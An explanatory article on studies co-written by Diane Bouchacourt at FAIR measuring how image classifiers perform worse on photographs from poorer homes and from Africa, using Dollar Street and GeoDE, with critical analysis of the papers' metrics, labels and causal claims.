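# Diane Bouchacourt on geographic and income gaps in object recognition

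## What did Bouchacourt and her colleagues study, and how are the gaps measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category, such as "stove" or "toothbrush". Classifiers make more mistakes on photographs from some parts of the world than others, and more on photographs of poor homes than rich ones. These programs are used in photo albums, image search and aids for the visually impaired, so the errors affect some users more than others. Diane Bouchacourt, a machine-learning researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, co-wrote three papers in 2023 and 2024 on how large these gaps are, what factors are associated with them and what might reduce them.

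Bouchacourt's undated personal web page lists her as a research scientist in FAIR's Montreal laboratory, which she joined after a doctorate at Oxford. She studies robustness there, meaning whether a model still recognises an object when its pose, lighting or surroundings change. As part of that work, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) published human annotations on sixteen such factors in *ImageNet-X*. The annotation method was used again in the research on poorer homes.

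### The 2019 study

The work on geography and income starts from an earlier study at the same laboratory, then called Facebook AI Research. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial recognition services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one model trained only on public data. The test photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection of household scenes labeled with each family's country and income. Each system returned a ranked list of guesses, and human judges decided whether any of the first five matched the object's label.

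All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. By country, accuracy was on average about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. The judges all lived in the United States, which could have biased their decisions, though the researchers thought the effect was very small.

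Individual pictures suggested why. All six systems labelled soap from a Nepalese household on $288 a month as "food", and Microsoft's added cheese, bread and cake. For soap from a British household on $1,890 a month, the guesses included "sink" and, from one system, "soap dispenser". The soap itself looks different in the two homes, while toothbrushes appear in different settings because a family without a bathroom keeps them somewhere else. DeVries and colleagues also pointed to how researchers gather training images. The big collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers mostly found images by searching in English. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi brings up quite different pictures.

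These explanations were plausible, but they were drawn from examples. Nobody had yet counted how often each kind of difference occurred or how often it coincided with a mistake, and nobody knew whether the gap would close by itself as models improved.

### Three papers and two changes of title

Researchers at FAIR studied both matters in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023). They asked annotators how Dollar Street photographs differ from typical images of the same object, then checked which differences were common among models' errors. Bouchacourt is fifth of the six authors. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year under a new title, *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies with Factor Annotations*.

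The benchmark study has a similar history. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared nearly 100 models to find out whether better scores on the field's usual tests had brought better results around the world. ("Generalization" is a model's ability to handle images unlike those it learned from.) Bouchacourt is third of four authors. For the ICLR conference in 2024 the authors renamed it *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Generalization on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*

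Both new titles make weaker claims than the old ones. The causes study's title changed from pinpointing why accuracy falls to exploring why, which no longer implies that the study identified a cause. The benchmark study's title replaced "real-world" with a description of the two datasets used, which is fairer because two collections of object photographs don't represent the whole real world. The authors also softened the text of the causes study. In the preprint, they concluded that their labels "can explain" the differences in accuracy. In the published version, they call the labels "indicative" of those differences and concede that the analysis is "inherently not causal".

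The third paper, *Embracing Diversity* (2024), concerns a remedy, a classifier that represents each category in more than one way. It is by Mazda Moayeri, Michael Rabbat, Mark Ibrahim and Bouchacourt, in that order, according to the *Diane Bouchacourt* page of dblp, a public computer science bibliography. Besides Bouchacourt, only Ibrahim worked on all three papers.

### ImageNet and the two kinds of test

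Researchers usually test object recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its makers searched the web for pictures using the names of things, and people then checked the labels. The standard test version has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Most of ImageNet's pictures come from North America and Western Europe.

That origin matters because of distribution shift, the difference between the images a model learned from and those it is used on. Stoves in Burundi and Denmark look very different, and a model trained mainly on Danish stoves may fail to recognize Burundian ones. Researchers have built test sets for distribution shift, such as ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and ObjectNet, which varies an object's pose and background. The designers of these sets chose in advance what would vary. Richards and colleagues used photographs of ordinary objects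 from around the world because those vary in many ways at once, without anyone planning it.

They tested models in two ways. A model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes can only answer with one of those classes, so testing it on Dollar Street requires translating the Dollar Street labels into ImageNet's. Some translations are loose. "Armchair" becomes "rocking chair", "source of cool" becomes "electric fan", and "roof" becomes "tile roof". A model gets no credit for recognising thatch or corrugated iron if only "tile roof" counts as correct. Where such roofs are more common in poorer homes, the translation could add to the measured gap.

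The other way is zero-shot classification, which needs no translation and no training on labelled examples for the task. It relies on models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training, which used 400 million image-text pairs in the original version, adjusts both parts so that an image and its own caption produce similar lists and mismatched pairs produce dissimilar ones. To classify a photograph, a researcher writes out the names of the candidate classes, which can be the dataset's own labels, and the model picks the name whose list is closest to the photograph's.

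Richards and colleagues tested 18 models zero-shot, 17 of them versions of CLIP. They tested the rest on ImageNet's fixed classes. This complicates comparisons between older ImageNet models and zero-shot CLIP models, because the tests differ as well as the models.

The studies also score models differently. The benchmark study compares regions by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. Gustafson and colleagues used top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's first five guesses. Top-5 scores are never lower than top-1 scores and usually higher, so gaps from the two papers are not directly comparable.

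### Dollar Street and GeoDE

Dollar Street began at Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, as a way to show how people live on different incomes. In 2022, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues turned it into a machine learning dataset, described in *The Dollar Street Dataset*. Gapminder's photographers, some professional and some volunteers, spent up to a day in each home and worked through a list of up to 289 topics. Families received a token gift, such as a portrait, but no payment.

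"Income" here means monthly consumption per adult, which Gapminder estimated from what the family reported and adjusted for local prices. It includes the value of food the family grows and eats, so it reflects a farming household's living standard better than a wage would. The estimates range from $26.99 to $19,671 a month, with a median of $685.

Both FAIR papers imply that households took the pictures themselves, but Gaviria Rojas and colleagues describe Dollar Street as a photographers' project. The word "crowdsourced" in the ICLR title therefore fits Dollar Street poorly, though it does fit the other dataset, GeoDE. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) commissioned GeoDE's photographs from more than 4,500 paid workers through Appen, a company that recruits people for such tasks, at a cost of $1.08 an image.

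| | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 38,479 | 61,940 |
| Labels | 289 topics | 40 classes |
| Countries | 63 | mostly 19 |
| Regions | Africa, America, Asia, Europe | Africa, Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia, West Asia |
| Photographers | Gapminder's teams, in 404 homes | Paid workers, using a phone app |
| Household income | Yes | No |

These are the full collections. Richards and colleagues worked with 96 Dollar Street classes, and Gustafson and colleagues annotated about 14,000 of its images.

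GeoDE is the easier test, at least for models with ImageNet's fixed classes. Its categories are broad, and one may match as many as 25 ImageNet classes, any of which counts as correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues also told their workers to photograph well-lit, unobstructed objects that filled at least a quarter of the frame. Dollar Street has dim rooms and half-hidden objects, and some of its labels describe an object's function instead of its form. If a family brushes its teeth by hand, a photograph of the hand may be labeled "toothbrush". DeVries and colleagues found "refrigerators" that were pots and pans for keeping things cool, and a model that correctly identifies a pot in such a picture is marked wrong.

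The regions do not match either. Most of GeoDE's African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and every contributor needed a smartphone. Dollar Street covers 18 African countries, including Burundi, Malawi and Somalia, and has pictures from homes without internet access. Its African sample is therefore poorer than GeoDE's, so a smaller gap on GeoDE is not surprising.

### The regional gap

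Richards and colleagues measure inequality between regions with a quantity they call geographic disparity, here the regional gap. If P_i is a model's accuracy on photographs from region i, then

regional gap = max |P_i − P_j|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of regions. In practice this means subtracting the worst region's accuracy from the best region's. The table applies the formula to two models with invented accuracies, on a test with equally many images from each region.

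| Invented accuracies (%) | Europe | Americas | Asia | Africa | Average | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70 | 66 | 62 | 54 | 63 | 16 points |
| Newer model | 76 | 71 | 66 | 55 | 67 | 21 points |

The newer model scores higher in every region, and its average is up four points. But Europe gained six points and Africa only one, so the gap between them grew from 16 points to 21, which the average doesn't show.

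Overall accuracy can hide even more when regions supply unequal numbers of images. About a fifth of Dollar Street's photographs come from African homes, so if a model's accuracy on all of them fell by ten points, its overall accuracy would fall by only about two. Asia supplies some 17,000 images, more than twice as many as any other region, so it affects the average most. The regional gap doesn't depend on these proportions, because each region's accuracy counts once regardless of how many images it has.

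Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one version of CLIP on GeoDE. It scored 85.8% on European photographs and 78.7% on African ones, with the other four regions in between, so the regional gap was 7.1 points. The average score was 82.8%, but the error rate was 50% higher on African photographs (21.3%) than on European ones (14.2%).

The measure depends only on the regions with the highest and lowest accuracy, so a model that improved only in the regions between them would show no change. It also treats each region as a unit, although "Asia" in Dollar Street includes both Bangladesh and South Korea. Region is correlated with income, too, and the African homes in the collection tend to be poorer than the European ones. Gustafson and colleagues therefore also sorted the photographs into low, middle and high incomes and compared accuracy across the three groups. The income gap is the difference in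 accuracy between the high and low groups, and of the two datasets only Dollar Street has the income data to measure it.

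## Have better benchmark scores narrowed the gap between regions?

As of 2023, better benchmark scores had not narrowed the gap between regions. Richards and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with higher benchmark scores had larger regional gaps on Dollar Street, with no clear trend on GeoDE. Average accuracy rose on both datasets, but by less than on standard benchmarks.

The 98 models cover 16 architectures, or network designs. They range from small networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes to versions of CLIP trained on up to 2 billion image-text pairs. The researchers downloaded pretrained models and ran each one on ImageNet, the standard generalization benchmarks and the two geographic datasets. The models differ in many ways at once, so a trend across them doesn't show which difference caused it.

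### Slower progress on photographs from around the world

For each test, the researchers plotted the models' accuracy against their accuracy on ImageNet and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the progress rate. A rate of 1 means a model one point better on ImageNet tends to be one point better on the other test.

| Test | Net improvement (points) | Progress rate | Rate divided by Dollar Street's | R² |
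|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 18.9 | 0.53 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs matched to ImageNet) | 37.7 | 1.18 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 63.0 | 1.37 | 2.6 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-Rendition (artistic images) | 73.4 | 1.50 | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet | 51.8 | 1.46 | 2.8 | 0.90 |
| Average of the last three | 62.8 | 1.44 | 2.7 | 0.82 |

R² measures how closely the models fit the line, where 1 is a perfect fit. For every ten points gained on ImageNet, models gained about 14 points on the last three tests and about five on Dollar Street. The ratio of 2.7 is 1.44 divided by 0.53.

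The paper presents this comparison inconsistently. It defines the "progress gap" as the difference between two rates, which would be 1.44 − 0.53 = 0.91, but its table lists ratios. The abstract describes the headline figure of 2.5 as the speed of progress on ImageNet relative to progress on global data. ImageNet's rate is 1 by construction, so that ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9. The 2.5 makes more sense as a comparison with the generalization benchmarks, which is how the body of the paper uses it.

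The lag was smaller on GeoDE, where accuracy rose by 33.5 points. Accuracy on the three harder benchmarks rose 1.9 times as much as on GeoDE and 3.3 times as much as on Dollar Street. Part of the contrast also comes from the models' starting accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet-Rendition rose by 73 points, so the weakest model can't have scored above 27%. Accuracy will always show a large gain on a test where the weakest models score that low and the best score high.

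Other researchers have found that ImageNet scores are also an unreliable guide to performance outside household objects. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical datasets, including images from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several of these, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better. The problem is milder on Dollar Street, where models with higher ImageNet accuracy did better quite predictably, but the gains were small.

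### The gap between Europe and Africa

Models did best on European photographs and worst on African ones. The gap between the two regions on Dollar Street was 5.4 points at the low end of ImageNet scores and 19.1 points at the high end. That is about three and a half times as large, so the authors say the gap has "more than tripled". Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe.

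The increase is smaller when measured from a mid-range model. ResNets, a family of networks from 2015 that researchers still use as a baseline, had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5, which are 2.5 and 1.5 points larger, so most of the tripling occurs among models weaker than a typical ResNet. Those models aren't necessarily old, although the paper's discussion refers to the "earliest" models. The weaker ones include TinyNet and LCNet, which are designed for modest hardware and came out years after ResNet.

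On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in all regions, and better scores on the standard tests did not predict a smaller gap. In an appendix, Richards and colleagues call their results on GeoDE and Dollar Street "very similar". The gap does persist on both datasets, but it grew only on Dollar Street.

The researchers also tested whether scale narrows the gap, comparing models by amount of training data and CLIP models by number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Neither more data nor more parameters reduced the gap on either dataset. On Dollar Street the average gap seemed to grow with scale, but the researchers concede that the error bars "don't allow us to draw any conclusive trends". In the caption for the same plots, they write that scaling "exacerbates" the gap, which is a stronger claim than the results support. The comparison by training data also mixes the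 two kinds of test, because most of the models with the largest training sets are zero-shot CLIP models.

### Has inequality really tripled?

A very weak model cannot have a large gap in percentage points. If it recognises 8% of European photographs, the gap is at most eight points, even if it recognises none from Africa. Higher accuracy leaves room for a larger gap, so some growth in the gap is to be expected. The table shows two invented cases, each with a weak and a strong model.

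| Invented accuracies (%) | Europe | Africa | Gap (points) | Europe ÷ Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, weak model | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Case A, strong model | 37 | 18 | 19 | 2.1 |
| Case B, weak model | 20 | 14 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Case B, strong model | 48 | 29 | 19 | 1.7 |

In both cases, accuracy rises by 28 points in Europe and 15 in Africa, which roughly matches the pattern in the study, and the gap grows from six points to 19. The relative gap widens in case B but narrows in case A, where the weak model is three times as accurate in Europe as in Africa and the strong model is only about twice as accurate.

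Which case is closer to the truth depends on how badly the weakest models did. If accuracy rises almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa, the ratio of European to African accuracy can fall only if it was already about two or higher. With a gap of 5.4 points, a ratio of two means an accuracy of 10.8% in Europe and 5.4% in Africa. Those scores are very low but possible on this test. In one of the paper's experiments, a vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of network than a ResNet, averaged only 23.5% on Dollar Street, with a regional gap of 17.1 points. Its accuracy in its worst region must have been below that average, so it was at least 1.7 times as accurate in its best region as in its worst.

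It is fair to say that the gap in percentage points tripled, but that doesn't establish that models became three times as unequal. The gap in points matters to users whatever the ratio, because someone photographing a hundred objects in a European home would get 19 more correct answers from the better models than someone doing the same in an African home.

### Do the labels create the gap?

Besides roofs, other Dollar Street categories are also loosely translated into ImageNet's labels. "Shower" becomes "shower curtain". "Washing clothes" becomes "washing machine" and "doing dishes" becomes "dishwasher", though many families do both by hand. The translation of "home" to "manufactured home", a prefabricated house or trailer, doesn't disadvantage only the poor, since it also rules out most houses in Europe.

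If the translation excludes more photographs from Africa, it could produce a growing gap by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer is possible for 80% of European photographs and 50% of African ones. A model that recognises 20% of objects in both regions will score 16% and 10%, a gap of six points. A better model that recognises 60% in both will score 48% and 30%. The measured gap triples to 18 points, even though each model recognises objects equally well in both regions. The same effect would lower the progress rate on Dollar Street, because even a perfect model would score well below 100%.

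Richards and colleagues can partly answer this objection with their zero-shot models, which need no translation. The best CLIP model still had a gap of 17.0 points, so translation can't be the whole reason for the gap. It could still be part of the reason the gap grew. Ruling that out would require a clear trend among the zero-shot models alone. The study's closest evidence is a comparison of CLIP models by size, but the error bars were too wide to show a clear trend.

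The original labels also have problems. Annotators working for Gustafson and colleagues disputed the labels of 2,476 images, 18.1% of those they examined. A second group of annotators, from several continents, then reviewed the disputed images. They rejected the label in 88% of judgements on "toilet paper", where the photographs included leaves, and 84% on "refrigerators", where they included clay pots. Annotators from the region where a photograph was taken rejected labels about as often as outsiders did (49.1% and 46.8%), so ignorance of local customs doesn't explain the disputes.

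Some of the gap depends on how the test labels objects. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes a test of CLIP on 270 Dollar Street topics, with some captions naming the object and others giving its function. CLIP's scores generally rose with household income when the captions named the object. With function captions, its success at retrieving the right images varied less between income groups but was lower overall. Captions that gave both name and function almost removed the relationship between income and how well CLIP matched images to text, and the poorest groups gained most.

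### Region or income?

Region is hard to separate from income in Dollar Street. In the subset that Gustafson and colleagues tabulated, 55% of African images come from low-income homes and 7% from high-income ones, while half of the European images come from high-income homes and none from low-income ones. Asia has about four times as many images as Europe. Richards and colleagues nevertheless describe the datasets as having "roughly balanced numbers of samples per region", and cite in support Gustafson and colleagues, who call the distribution across regions and incomes "far from uniform".

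The benchmark study includes one check for income, in an appendix. It divides Dollar Street into four income groups and, within two of them, compares the accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models for Europe and Africa. Accuracy was 51.9% for Europe and 45.2% for Africa in one group, and 61.1% for Europe and 52.5% for Africa in the other. Before rounding, the gaps were 6.6 and 8.7 points.

Region therefore seems to matter even among households with broadly similar incomes. But these gaps are about half the best CLIP model's 17.0-point gap, which suggests that income accounts for a good part of the usual Europe–Africa difference, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. Even within one quarter of the income range, the African homes could still be poorer than the European ones. The check also covers only one model, so it can't show whether the gap between households of similar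 income has grown as models improved, and the widening could be mostly due to wealth.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 98-model comparison with models from 2025 and 2026, or to have published a test of current chat assistants' accuracy on Dollar Street or GeoDE. Several smaller studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether the gap is shrinking.

The study closest in design supports the original result, though for income instead of region. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) tested a way to predict how well models will perform on unfamiliar images, using 27 ImageNet models and 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on Dollar Street. The models their method ranked highest raised accuracy for all income groups "proportionally", but gained more points on photographs from richer homes. A proportional gain widens the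 gap in points but leaves the ratio between groups unchanged, as in the example with the faulty labels. These models also use ImageNet's fixed classes, so the labels could again be part of the cause.

Results from Meta's later models are more encouraging. *DINOv3* (2025) compares three generations of models that learn from images without captions. The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 19.7 points for SEERv2 to 15.7 for DINOv2 and 14.0 for DINOv3, while the income gap fell from 26.9 points to 23.1 and then 21.3. The scoring method differs from that of the 98-model study, so only the direction of change can be compared.

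DINOv3 scored 90.7% on European images, which leaves little room to improve, so accuracy on African images can get closer in percentage points even if the ratio between the two error rates stays the same. That is roughly what happened. The error rate on African images was 2.4 times the European rate for SEERv2 and 2.5 times for both later models.

To test the effect of much more data, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models similar to CLIP, in three sizes, on 1, 10 or 100 billion distinct image-text pairs (*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, 2025). Every model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so pairs in the two smaller datasets were repeated. Because little else varied, this tests the effect of data scale more cleanly than comparing downloaded models does.

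| Model size | Dollar Street income gap, 1 billion pairs | Dollar Street income gap, 100 billion pairs | GeoDE regional gap, 1 billion pairs | GeoDE regional gap, 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 30.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Large | 32.2 | 32.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling to 100 billion pairs reduces these disparities. On GeoDE, it did so for every model size, but by less than one point. On Dollar Street, only the small model's income gap shrank clearly, and at 100 billion pairs the larger models had larger gaps. GeoDE is now so easy that the large model gets only 4.8% of its images wrong, compared with 47.4% on Dollar Street. The researchers used the ImageNet translation for Dollar Street, so some of the errors there probably come from the labels.

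For newer models that can answer questions about images, the closest evidence concerns cultural knowledge rather than object recognition. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 95.3% of the image questions about China and 67.4% of those about Algeria. Its highest score was for China rather than a Western country, but Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two of the other models tested, PaliGemma2-10B and Molmo-7B-D, did slightly better on the United States than on China.

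## Why do models make more mistakes on images from poorer homes?

The most likely reason is that objects in poorer homes look different from those in training images, which come mostly from richer countries. Some of the measured gap also comes from doubtful labels in the test. No study has established how much each contributes.

### The same pattern in very different models

Gustafson and colleagues tested eight models on Dollar Street photographs from high-, middle- and low-income homes. All eight did worst on the low-income group.

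| Top-5 accuracy (%) | High income | Middle income | Low income | Income gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 92.6 | 83.4 | 66.9 | 25.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 73.4 | 22.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 91.2 | 82.9 | 68.2 | 23.0 |
| SEER | 89.6 | 81.7 | 64.3 | 25.3 |
| MLP-Mixer | 88.3 | 79.9 | 61.9 | 26.4 |
| ViT | 88.3 | 79.9 | 61.3 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.5 | 77.4 | 58.4 | 28.1 |
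| BEiT | 64.9 | 60.4 | 51.7 | 13.2 |

CLIP ViT-B/32, the model the researchers examined most closely, got 7.4% of the photographs from high-income homes wrong and 33.1% of those from low-income homes, an error rate about four and a half times as high. A diagram at the front of the paper gives its low-income accuracy as 62%, but the 25.7-point drop reported in the text implies an accuracy of 66.9%. The researchers say they chose this model because it had the highest accuracy, but in their appendix CLIP ResNet-50 is more accurate at every income level.

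All eight models have the gap. BEiT's is the smallest, but only because it does so badly on images from richer homes. The models differ widely in design and training. Some were trained on labelled images, the CLIP models on images with captions, and SEER mainly on unlabelled Instagram photographs. The cause is therefore probably something they share, such as the kind of images used to train them or the test used to evaluate them.

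### Describing how the photographs differ

To find out what was unusual about the photographs, Gustafson and colleagues used the method of ImageNet-X. For that project, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had annotators compare each of 50,000 ImageNet test images and 12,000 training images with three typical images of the same class, because it is hard to say how an image is unusual by looking at it alone. Gustafson and colleagues had ten or twelve annotators in South-East Asia (the paper gives both numbers) do the same for about 14,000 Dollar Street images.

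The researchers chose prototypes, or typical images, for each class by taking the three images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. Where this yielded no suitable images, they picked prototypes by hand. Annotators then selected every factor label that distinguished an image from its prototypes.

| What differs | Factor labels |
|---|---|
| The object itself | colour, shape, texture, pattern, subcategory |
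| Its position and visibility | pose, partial view, smaller, larger, blocked by an object, blocked by a person |
| The rest of the picture | background, multiple objects, brighter, darker, style |

"Subcategory" means a distinct type within the class, such as a minivan among cars. "Texture" refers to the object's surface, and ImageNet-X gives the example of a shorn sheep. "Pattern" refers to features such as stripes.

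Annotators ticked 3.2 labels per image on average, most often pose, background and pattern. Most labels were about equally common at every income level, but annotators ticked texture for 10.2% of low-income images, 4.2% of middle-income ones and 2.0% of high-income ones.

### Which labels accompany mistakes?

A common label will turn up often among errors whether or not it has anything to do with them. The error ratio corrects for this by comparing a label's frequency among a model's errors with its frequency among all images:

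error ratio = (P(factor | error) − P(factor)) / P(factor).

A ratio of 0 means the label is as common among errors as elsewhere, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. The paper misleadingly describes a ratio of 2 as "2x more likely", but by the formula such a label is three times as common among errors. The ratio in ImageNet-X had no subtraction, so its neutral value was 1.

The table gives the labels with the highest reported ratios for CLIP ViT-B/32. "Occlusion" means that another object blocks part of the view.

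| Images | Labels most associated with errors (error ratio) |
|---|---|
| All | texture (0.88), occlusion (0.76), smaller (0.73) |
| Low income | texture (1.7), occlusion (1.2), darker (0.9) |
| High income | smaller (2.8) |
| Africa | texture (1.6), occlusion (0.9), darker (0.8) |
| The Americas | smaller (1.2), multiple objects (0.3) |
| Europe | smaller (2.8), multiple objects (0.7) |

Gustafson and colleagues conclude that texture, occlusion and darker lighting are the factors most associated with the gaps. In richer homes, CLIP's mistakes are more strongly associated with objects that take up little of the picture, and texture is not among the top five labels. The African results resemble the low-income ones, which is expected because so many of the African photographs come from poor homes.

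Texture is also linked to errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues studied about 2,200 models and found that texture, subcategory and occlusion were most strongly associated with errors, whatever the model's design. Image classifiers therefore seem to have a general weakness with unusual textures, which are more common in poorer homes.

### How much of the gap does texture account for?

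Texture accounts for less of the gap than its high ratio might suggest. If 10.2% of low-income images carry the label and the error ratio is 1.7, the share of low-income errors that carry it is

10.2% × (1 + 1.7) ≈ 27.5%.

So more than 70% of the low-income images that CLIP misclassifies have no texture label. Combining this share with CLIP's 33.1% error rate on low-income images gives the following estimates.

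| Per 1,000 low-income images | With texture label | Without texture label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 102 | 898 | 1,000 |
| CLIP's errors | 91 | 240 | 331 |
| Error rate | 89% | 27% | 33% |

CLIP fails on nearly all the images with an unusual texture, but there aren't many of them. Without them, its error rate on images from low-income homes would still be about 27%, compared with 7.4% for high-income homes. About 19 points of the 25.7-point gap would remain.

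The calculation assumes that the ratio of 1.7 compares low-income errors with all low-income images. If the researchers instead compared those errors with the whole collection, where texture labels are rarer, texture would account for even fewer of the errors.

Ratios for single classes are less reliable because they rest on few images. The paper's introduction highlights sofas, where texture has a ratio of 7.2 among African images. By the formula, a ratio that high requires that at most 12% of those images carry the texture label. For sofas in low-income homes, texture isn't among the top three labels, and the highest ratio is 0.5, for pattern.

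### Objects that change most with income

The researchers also asked whether the classes that look most different in rich and poor homes are the ones on which models lose most accuracy. For each class and each pair of income groups, they compared the mix of factor labels using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the two mixes and M is their average, the distance is

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)),

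where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The distance is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they diverge.

Roofs, ceilings and diapers differed most between low- and high-income homes, while vegetable plots, phones and pens hardly differed. The drop in accuracy between income groups was three times as large for the quarter of classes that varied most as for the quarter that varied least. The trend across regions was similar but weaker.

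This is stronger evidence than the error ratios because it links a difference in appearance between rich and poor homes directly to a difference in accuracy. It is still a correlation, as Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge.

### Background and spurious correlations

Background matters for some objects, though it is not among the leading labels overall. Among African images, it has the highest ratio of any label for showers (1.2) and bathrooms (1.1). It also has the highest ratio in 14 of the 47 countries the researchers tabulated, compared with 10 for texture. Most of those 14 ratios are small, however, and only those for Pakistan and Sri Lanka exceed 1, while nine of the ten for texture do.

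Another reason to treat the country figures with caution is that some countries' photographs come from only one or two households, according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023). A country's leading label may therefore describe one family's walls and lighting.

The error ratio also tends to understate how often common labels accompany errors. A label on half of all images can be at most twice as common among errors as it is overall, so its ratio can't exceed 1. Texture is on 10.2% of low-income images, so its ratio can reach 8.8. Background is one of the labels annotators ticked most often, so it could accompany more errors than texture does despite its lower ratio.

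Even where background accompanies errors, it may not cause them. A model trained on photographs of showers in tiled bathrooms may come to rely on the tiles and miss an ordinary shower head on a bare concrete wall. That error comes from a spurious correlation, because only the surroundings have changed. In a home without piped water, however, the "shower" may be a bucket in a yard. The background is unusual there too, but the model fails mainly because the bucket looks nothing like the showers in its training photographs. The 2019 study contained examples of both problems, with toothbrushes kept in unfamiliar rooms and soap that itself looked different.

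An annotator would tick "background" for both showers, so the factor labels don't distinguish these cases. To separate them, researchers would need to test models on the same object against different backgrounds.

### Whose homes are in the training images?

Gustafson and colleagues first checked two simpler explanations, image quality and class imbalance, and concluded that they explain very little. The correlation between an image's resolution and a model's accuracy was below 0.05 in magnitude for every model. The correlation between accuracy and the number of training images in a class was between 0.10 and 0.22 for the five models they could check, so class size explains at most about 5% of the variation.

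That conclusion goes a little too far. Resolution is only one part of image quality and doesn't capture dim lighting, which their own labels link to errors. A class count gives the number of stove images in the training set, but not what kinds of homes they came from.

In an appendix to the benchmark study, Richards and colleagues call the exact mechanism an open question and list their main hypotheses:

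- Training collections contain too few images from some regions.
- Objects differ between regions in texture, occlusion and lighting, and models may rely too heavily on these features and on spurious ones such as backgrounds.
- Low-income homes are scarce in training data and also look different.

A model trained on few images of poor homes has little chance to learn what their stoves and roofs look like. The authors argue that this imbalance in the training data must be causing the gap, because the gap persists across so many kinds of model. But all those models were given the same tests, and a flaw in the tests would also make the gap persist across them.

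Richards and colleagues estimated the imbalance in LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web that many CLIP models use for training. They matched a filtered sample of LAION images to the most similar Dollar Street photographs, and counted an image as Western if its closest matches came from Europe or the Americas, including Latin America. Almost 60% of the images counted as Western, though those regions have less than a quarter of the world's people. The method assigned 2.24 times as many images to Europe as to Africa. These estimates are rough, since a well-furnished kitchen in Nairobi could easily count as European.

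In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) later used captions instead. They identified the countries named in English captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, in three large training collections. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could match to a country, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Countries with larger economies tended to have larger shares (a correlation of 0.82). The shares also depended heavily on the language of the captions. In LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%.

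To test whether an imbalance in the training data causes the gap, Richards and colleagues took a ViT pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on Dollar Street images. They kept the number of images constant while raising the Western share from 50% to 100%, and the gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled. The mix of training images can therefore affect the gap. But Western homes in Dollar Street are also richer, so the experiment changed income along with region. Its training set was small and came from the same collection as the test images.

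In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind. They trained CLIP-like models on 10 billion image-text pairs, using either English captions only or captions from around the world, machine-translated into English. With English-only data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for the poorest group and 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With global data, the gap was 27.4 points. Overall accuracy on Dollar Street rose by 1.4 points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.1.

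Removing the English filter closed about a sixth of the income gap, which supports the training-data explanation but leaves most of the gap unexplained. Even the global web is not a fair sample of the world's homes, since families without internet access rarely post pictures of theirs. More representative data might close more of the gap. The researchers also matched Dollar Street's labels only loosely to ImageNet's, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

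### Is the evidence circular?

The method of choosing prototypes builds some association between factor labels and errors into the factor study. A prototype is an image that is very easy for a model, so images that differ from it are, to some extent, bound to be harder for models.

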